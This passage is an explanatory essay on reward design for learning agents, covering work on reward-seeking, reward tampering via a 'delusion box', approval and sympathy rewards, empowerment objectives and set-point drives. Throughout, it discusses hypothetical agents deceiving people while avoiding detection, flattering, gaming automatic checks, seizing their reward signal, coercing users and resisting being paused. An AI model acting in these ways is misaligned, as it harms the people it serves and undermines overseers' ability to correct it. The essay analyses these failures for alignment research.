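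In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he concludes that non-behaviorist rewards are necessary for alignment if designers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient. He admits that he had struggled to explain how such rewards escape his own argument. Part of his answer is that they can pause learning at chosen moments. For example, a detector that has learned to respond to other people's feelings when they are present need not unlearn that response from experiences when they are absent.

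Byrnes's posts from the summer of 2026 keep his main argument but add doubts and qualifications. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July, he debates himself, as a pessimist and an optimist, about whether even human honesty depends on some chance of being caught. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A far more intelligent agent might be so sure of its lies that it wouldn't imagine this. The optimist answers that people also take pride in being honest, and can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who could never catch them lying. Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real.

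In the FAQ later that month, Byrnes calls reinforcement learning combined with planning a terrifying way to build AGI, but not certain to be fatal, and says a solution probably exists. He leaves today's language models aside because he thinks their behaviour still comes mostly from imitating human text.

*Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, from August, matches each of four ways of training language models to a typical fault. Imitation brings in human vices, and rewards for human approval encourage flattery. Automatic checks on code or answers encourage a model to satisfy the check by any means. Byrnes cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. When another language model acts as judge, he expects attempts to trick it on hard tasks, but not the absurdly literal solutions that automatic checks encourage, because the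 judge can roughly follow the intention behind its instructions.

This is more varied than the 2025 claim that behaviorist rewards in general will eventually lead to scheming. Byrnes does not withdraw that claim in the August post, since he discusses how models behave and sets aside any deeper motives. He also warns that language models are not his main area of expertise.

### Whether agents want reward at all

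Training on a reward does not necessarily make an agent want the reward itself. Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward mainly strengthens the processes in the agent that led to it. In his example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens habits such as spotting rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later works out that it could get reward by pressing the button itself, Turner sees no reason for it to do so, because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, not about the button.

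A robot that wants rubbish in the bin may even have a reason to avoid the button. It can foresee that pressing the button would teach it to do so again, and that less rubbish would reach the bin as a result. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. Some theorems guarantee that a learning agent ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only if it tries every option often enough. A real agent would not do that if some options could destroy it.

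Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning in a world model. In a 2025 note, he added that he had not originally considered the effects of pretraining. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement could strengthen thoughts about them from the start.

*Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which that can happen. The model divides an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on habits suited to the task. Either approach can eventually solve every task. Training makes the agent use whichever approach is getting more reward more often, and the more an approach is used, the faster it improves. What the agent learns on one task partly carries over to the others.

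With a single task, reasoning about reward wins out over habits if it starts out more successful and the habits don't improve too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. Adding tasks can make it win when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose there are 50 games, and a habit learned in one is useless in the rest, while practice at reasoning about reward in one game has a tenth of its effect in every other game. If practice in a game improves both by 1 unit in that game, a round of training on all 50 improves each habit by 1 unit but improves reasoning about reward in each game by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9 units.

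In the full model, reward-seeking can therefore come to dominate even when it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough. The number of tasks needed rises as its initial probability falls, roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot. This assumes that reasoning about reward has an advantage in skill on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do.

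The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a game through habit does nothing to improve an agent's performance when it reasons about reward. The proposed tests, on small language models with measurable skills, have not yet confirmed the essay's model. One commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training may favour general skills. But the question is not purely theoretical, since the essay reports that researchers have seen reasoning about reward emerge in language models without setting out to produce it.

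Turner's argument also applies to intrinsic reward. A robot rewarded for its prediction errors may come to want prediction errors, new rooms, or just to open doors, depending on what its training strengthened. Specifying a drive therefore doesn't determine what the agent will want any more reliably than specifying a task reward does.

An agent that does not want reward may still be unsafe. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes considers three ways that Silver and Sutton's proposed fitness agent, whose reward is based on bodily measurements, could turn out. It might seize control of its own reward signal. It might instead care about the measurements and force the user to exercise on pain of death. Or it might suggest sensible routines, as its designers intended. Only the first agent wants reward for its own sake, but the user has reason to fear the second as well.

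### Fitting desires to a reward

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats the question as a matter of degree. Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from acquiring desires. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala doesn't change what someone wants, but trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. In a brain-like AGI, reward would keep adjusting desires to match the reward function more and more closely.

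If an agent's desires closely match its reward function, it will also come to want whatever the function scores highly by mistake. If human feedback is part of the reward, the agent may want positive feedback enough to threaten people for it. The obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the agent's desires at some point while letting it keep learning facts.

Stopping too early makes the agent's desires depend on which experiences happened to come first, and those desires may not extend sensibly to new situations. Suppose the agent has learned to want "human flourishing", and new technology makes possible something that fits some of the phrase's associations and conflicts with others. A person would think about the case and consult their own moral feelings, but an agent without such feelings might decide almost at random. Byrnes describes the choice as one between bad options and offers no solution.

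Ordinary methods for preventing overfitting, which stop a model from learning accidental details of its data, would not help much either. They work if the intended goal is simpler than the faulty one. Byrnes doubts that "don't mislead people" is simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what other people believe. He expects an agent to learn not to get caught first, because getting caught leads directly to people's annoyance.

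Exploration affects how closely an agent's desires come to match its reward function. Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Avoiding the experience keeps his desires from changing. A strong curiosity drive works against this restraint because it leads the agent to try things, and each new source of reward it finds can create a new desire. This is useful if the agent's present desires are bad and further experience would correct them. If they are already good, curiosity may lead it to errors in its reward function that it would otherwise have avoided.

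### Changing the inputs instead of the world

An agent that could alter its own observations might get its reward without doing anything else. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed this with a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program to change its observations before they reach it. Their idealised agents consider every environment that a computer program could describe and choose the best plan, which no real computer could do.

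The table shows what the box offers to each of the four agents they compared.

| Agent | What it values | What it can get from the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | The highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved | Those observations, without achieving the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations it predicted correctly | Inputs that are perfectly predictable |
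| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out theories about the world | No new information about the world outside |

When the house robot is two steps from the cup, as in the television example, fetching it gives a return of 0.9. If the robot can program its sensors to report a delivered cup at every step, it receives a reward of 1 each time, for a return of 10. The goal-seeking robot has the same problem, because it uses the same camera to judge success.

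Suppose a knowledge-seeking robot has four equally likely theories about what is behind a door. If it opens the door, it learns which theory is right and gains log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information. If it instead paints a picture over its own camera image, it gains nothing from looking, because it already knows what the picture will be. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its observations accurate, even without a rule against self-deception.

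Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code is part of the environment, so that events in the world can change it. In reasonable circumstances, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it can supply its own reward as long as its code remains intact. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved entirely as intended.

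The result depends on how the agent measures knowledge. An agent that values large prediction errors would score well by filling its camera with random noise, creating its own noisy television. Orseau's early knowledge-seeking agents assumed a deterministic world. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by rewarding expected information gain, and proved that their agent does not treat noise as information.

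Resistance to reward tampering also depends on the agent judging its plans by how much they would teach it. Ring and Orseau's idealised agent does this by design, but a trained agent receives information gain as a number from a program. If it comes to want that number, as *Physics of RL* suggests it could, it will be as drawn to overwriting it as any other reward-seeker is to overwriting a score.

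An agent that never deceives itself still has no reason to care about anyone else. A knowledge-seeking house robot would keep its camera accurate to learn about the house, but it might also take the piano apart to learn more.

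## Drives designed to carry human purposes

A robot rewarded for learning might take its owner's piano apart, because it gets no reward for leaving the piano working. Some researchers would therefore build concern for people into the drive itself, by making the robot's reward depend on people's happiness, approval or freedom to act. The human brain is an obvious model, since people often help others without being paid.

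### Feeling for people one cannot see

Byrnes thinks the brain has a Sympathy Reward, which depends on whether other people are happy or suffering, and an Approval Reward, which depends on what they think of us. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that thoughts can trigger both. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing new has happened. Similarly, it hurts to believe that a distant friend is suffering.

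Byrnes uses a spider to explain why this takes a special mechanism. Evolution can build a detector that gives a bad signal when a big spider is in view, but not one for a spider that a person only believes is nearby, because there is nothing to see. Suppose the thought of an unseen spider starts with a value of −0.8 because it resembles the sight of one. If the thought brings no bad signal of its own, the learning rule moves that value toward zero. With α at 0.5, the value becomes −0.4, −0.2 and then −0.1, and the person learns to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

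Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor sits between the detector and the reward. It generalises from spiders in view to nearby spiders that are out of view, and sends an actual negative signal for both. If that signal is also −0.8, the estimate does not change and the person keeps avoiding the spider.

An agent that plans ahead might not need the predictor in this case, because an unseen spider may soon come into view. But a friend on another continent may suffer without our ever seeing it. If a house robot's reward fell whenever its camera showed its owner in pain, the robot could restore its reward by leaving the room. Leaving would not help if the reward depended on what the robot believed about its owner, because it would still believe the owner was in pain.

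Approval Reward might also explain why people behave well when nobody is watching. In one of Byrnes's examples, an all-powerful being offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but he would refuse. By his earlier argument, an agent with a behaviorist reward would gradually learn to accept such offers, because it keeps being rewarded for breaking rules undetected. Byrnes says that pressing the button would have consequences for him too. This fits his view that people reward themselves, perhaps thousands of times a day, by imagining how they look to those they admire.

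A designer who copied this drive would still have to decide whose approval counts. Byrnes observes that someone whose friends like baggy jeans takes pride in wearing them and in mocking a stranger's skinny jeans. A robot with the same drive would adopt the standards of whoever it admired, even cruel ones.

The proposal is a hypothesis about the brain, not a tested algorithm. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says the hypothesis needs much more work, especially experiments and maps of the connections between neurons, "to ground the armchair hypothesizing".

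### Approval after the caregiver leaves

A simpler kind of social reward has been through experiments. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, studied an agent that learns from a caregiver's approval and then has to manage alone. While the caregiver is present, the agent trains a neural network to predict how much approval each action will earn in each situation. Once the caregiver has gone, the network's predictions replace the approval:

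U = R_e + P R_s + (1 − P) R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's approval, and R_i is the network's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise.

The agent had to reach a green square in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and the caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching the square, so a trip of up to eight steps was worth making. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An agent without the network soon stopped reaching the square, which was the right response to its rewards because stepping forward was still penalized, turning on the spot was not, and reaching the square no longer earned a reward. The agent with the network kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

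This differs from secondary reinforcement, in which a click stops reinforcing behavior once food no longer follows it. The learned approval is part of the reward function as well as the value function. The network trains only on approval the caregiver gave, so it does not learn from the caregiver's absence that the square has become worthless.

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the network also helped agents trained with one obstacle adapt to grids with five. An agent that kept learning from its own predicted approval did significantly better than one that stopped learning, and did not differ significantly from one that still received the caregiver's rewards. The researchers suggest that approval may be easier to generalise than a policy, because the network only has to evaluate one action at a time, while the policy has to get a whole sequence right.

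In another test, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square. A boulder blocked that player's path, but the agent could pick it up and move it. After the caregiver left, the agent with the network kept clearing the path in new grids, while the agent without the network stopped helping.

The helpful behaviour depended on the network accurately copying the caregiver's approval. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly scored as good. The agent could not detect this error from its own reward, and the caregiver was no longer there to correct it.

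More time with the caregiver reduces such errors. Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the network's average squared error to about a tenth. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a learner is ready for independence when the improvement from one more piece of feedback would not justify providing it. They note that the learner can only roughly estimate that improvement, because it does not know what situations it will face.

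An agent that predicts approval perfectly can still miss the caregiver's purpose. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it might be more natural to praise the agent as soon as it moves the boulder, since its part is then done. But the agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, and might move them even when nobody needs to get past.

Although the agent computes the learned approval internally, the approval is also behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, because it depends only on the state of the grid and the agent's action. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that it resembles the reward models that companies train on people's ratings of language models, and Byrnes's objection to learned reward models applies to it too.

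### Moral rules written as formulas

A designer who does not trust approval can write a moral rule into the reward instead. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used this method to train a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

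One of the moral rewards was based on duty. It penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and was otherwise zero. Another was utilitarian and gave the model the sum of both players' points. When the opponent always defects, the duty-based reward doesn't penalise the model for defecting too, but the utilitarian reward favours cooperating, because the players then get 4 points in total instead of 2, even though the opponent gets all 4.

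Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of the strategies learned from these rewards also carried over to other games of the same kind. Because the rewards are written as formulas, anyone can read them and object to them, which is harder with values a model has learned from thousands of human ratings.

The evidence covers a narrow range of behaviour, since each game gave the model a choice of two moves, and the model had only 2 billion parameters. Penalising defection also requires a way to identify it. The rules of the game define which actions are defections, but in a business negotiation somebody would have to decide whether withholding a fact counts as betrayal or ordinary bargaining.

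### Giving people more options

A robot could instead try to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they have. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for Assistance via Empowerment, reward an assistant for the empowerment of the person it is helping:

R = R_original + c E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c sets its weight. If heavy boxes block a hallway, the robot clears a path without having to know where the person wants to go.

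Du and colleagues tested this in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person was trying to reach. Other assistants tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person succeeded in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

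| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, neither correct | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue, and neither moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, but people took longer to reach their goals with its help. Inferring the goal worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one.

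Du and colleagues also tested real people flying a simulated lunar lander. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so they rewarded the assistant for the variety of positions the craft could end up in. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

Some theory supports this kind of help. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, maximising a form of empowerment over a long enough period guarantees the person a minimum level of average reward. One assumption is that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The guarantee is for the average over possible goals, so an assistant could satisfy it while making an unusual goal harder to reach.

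A robot that serves several people has to decide whose options matter most. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start by measuring one person's power as

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ_g V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the robot's estimate of the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they had it. The sum covers many possible goals, and the robot does not try to guess which ones people have. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses offers four outcomes, each achievable with probability one half, so X = 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits.

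The robot's reward then combines everyone's power:

U = −(Σ_h X_h^(−ξ))^η

Suppose ξ is 1, η is 2 and there are two people. If each can choose among four certain outcomes, they have 2 bits each, and the robot's reward is −(¼ + ¼)², or −0.25. If one can choose among 16 outcomes and the other has only one, they still have 4 bits between them, but the reward falls to −(1/16 + 1)², or about −1.13. The formula therefore discourages the robot from concentrating power in a few people.

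Heitzig and Potham also designed the measure to encourage the robot to make promises. The robot assumes that people plan for the worst thing it might do within its commitments. If it labels its buttons clearly or promises to obey certain commands, people can rely on more of its behaviour, and their measured power should increase.

Byrnes warns in *Reward Function Design* that an agent could satisfy a goal that people "ultimately wind up in control" by taking control away from them now and returning it much later. Heitzig and Potham count power at every step, and an η above 1 limits how much power the robot will trade between times, though it can still make such trades.

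The designer still has to make value judgments about which people to include, which goals count as different, how far ahead to look and how strongly to penalize inequality. The formula would also count the ability to poison a neighbour as power, offset only by the neighbour's loss of power.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which uses a similar objective, lists further problems. An AI with this aim might manipulate people's beliefs, redistribute power among them, or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. A robot that helps people a great deal has a reason to resist being paused even if it places no value on its own survival, because people can achieve less while it is paused. Heitzig and Potham worked through the objective's effects in a range of simple situations, and claim only that it might be safer than giving an AI a utility function directly.

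### Rewards with a set point

Under these formulas, an agent's reward always increases with its power, just as a curious agent's reward always increases with the information it gains. Hunger is different because it stops once an animal has eaten enough. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews a theory that builds this limit into the reward. The theory develops Hull's idea that motivation comes from bodily needs.

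The agent monitors internal quantities such as temperature or battery charge, each with a set point. In a common version, the drive is the distance from all the set points, and reward is the amount by which an action reduces it:

d = √Σ(h* − h)²

r = d_before − d_after

Here h is a quantity's current level and h* is its set point. Suppose a robot's battery should be at 80 per cent and is at 50. Charging it to 80 earns a reward of 30, but charging it from 80 to 100 earns −20. If the battery is at 50 and a second quantity is 40 units from its own set point, the total distance is 50. Charging to 80 then reduces the distance only to 40, for a reward of 10, so a more urgent need makes charging less attractive.

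Maximising these rewards means staying close to the set points over time. For a run that never ends, the discounted rewards add up to

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting distance, d₀, so it does best by keeping later distances small. If γ were 1, the second term would disappear, so the result requires discounting.

A limited reward does not guarantee limited effort, because the agent also benefits from preventing future deviations. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that learned to shiver when a bell warned of cold, before its temperature dropped. A far more capable robot might prepare for power cuts by hoarding batteries or guarding its charger. Even if it gained nothing from charging above 80 per cent, it could keep benefiting from making that level more secure.

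The set points also describe the agent's needs, not its owner's. Yoshida and colleagues mention research on agents that track one another's internal states, which may lead them to help each other. A designer could give a house robot a set point for its owner's comfort, but the robot might then keep the owner warm and fed even when that stops the owner from doing what they would prefer. The research Yoshida and colleagues review includes simulated bodies and real robots, but does not test whether a set point makes a capable agent safer.

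### Curiosity with a purpose

A designer can also keep an ordinary curiosity drive and tell the robot what to be curious about. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, warn that a robot that chooses its own learning goals may waste time on useless skills, search someone's bag or enter a forbidden room. They propose giving it a purpose, a statement of what people want from it. The robot forms an internal version of the purpose, called a desire, and finds specific goals to satisfy it. For example, a desire to sort fruit could lead to the goal of putting bananas in a basket in one kitchen, and to the goal of putting apples in a pot in another.

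Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a version of this with a simulated robot arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. A person could say, "Learn to manipulate blue objects," and a language model picked the relevant ones from a list of objects in view. The arm then started near one of them. A third of its reward came from disagreement between predictive models, a third from getting within 15 centimetres of the object, and a third from lifting it by at least 5 centimetres.

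With this purpose, the robot did significantly better at tasks with the chosen cube than two robots that explored without one, but somewhat worse on unrelated tasks. It learned to pick up the cube and put it in a box, which the others had not begun to learn. The researchers ran each purpose-directed version only three times. The other robots also received no reward for lifting, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right object and how much from rewarding a useful intermediate step. A good exploration drive was supposed to make such rewards unnecessary.

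In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, Morelli and Santucci (2025) let the robot discover the purpose partly through reward. Their robot still explores for its own sake, but favours goals that share features with situations in which it has earned the user's reward. It also tries similar goals that have not yet earned a reward. In a grid world and on a real robot, agents using this approach collected more of the user's rewards than agents exploring without direction, especially with many distracting goals.

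The robot can still be wrong about which similarities matter. If it earns reward for putting cups in a cupboard, it might practise putting other round objects there, including the owner's goldfish bowl. A purpose such as "learn to manipulate blue objects" also covers a fragile blue vase. The designer can add "do not break things", but the robot must then decide which desire comes first when moving the vase would teach it something useful. Baldassarre and colleagues list choosing between desires as an unsolved problem, along with making sure that a desire matches the purpose behind it.

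### Deciding which risks are acceptable

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that complete alignment is impossible. Duro and Santucci, who worked on robots with purposes, are co-authors. The paper considers two ways to align a robot that keeps learning new skills. Engineers could try to build a moral agent that shares human values, but nobody knows how, and an autonomous agent might develop different ones. Or they could give the robot a set of values, but somebody would then have to choose the values for everyone else, settle conflicts between them, keep up as they change, and express all their exceptions in a form the robot can use.

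These difficulties make it implausible that an AI could match everyone's values perfectly, but they don't show that serious harm is unavoidable. People disagree about how a robot should balance honesty and kindness, yet almost everyone agrees that it should not kill its owner. Byrnes similarly argues in *Reward Function Design* that what people want from an AI may sometimes be confused or contradictory, but that an AI waiting for a chance to murder its users is clearly misaligned, and that preventing this is still an unsolved technical problem.

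Van Lier and colleagues compare robots to playgrounds. A designer can't stop children from falling, but can lower the climbing frame and put something soft underneath. They argue that the risk left after such precautions is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision. Limiting a risk means considering how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Justifying it means asking who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain redress. The judgement that a risk is acceptable must also be revised when circumstances change. For example, hotter summers have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

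They propose introducing robots in four stages. Developers first test what a robot can do and make its appearance match its abilities, for instance by removing eyes that cannot see. Experts then decide where it may work. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital uses it under supervision and works out which behaviours it may learn. People can have one at home only after these three stages, perhaps with a licence, as with some exotic pets.

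The comparison with animals is less reassuring for a robot that keeps learning. People can keep dogs safely because they know roughly what a dog's body and experience allow it to do. A robot with wheels and a gripper also has physical limits, but open-ended learning is meant to give it abilities that nobody predicted. The plan relies on somebody setting boundaries on what the robot may learn at home and keeping its learning within them. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the process and whether it could work for systems based on language models.

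Revising the judgement also requires being able to stop the robot. A robot arm on a table is easy to stop, but if a robot's drive gives it a reason to resist being paused, an early mistake could be much harder to correct.
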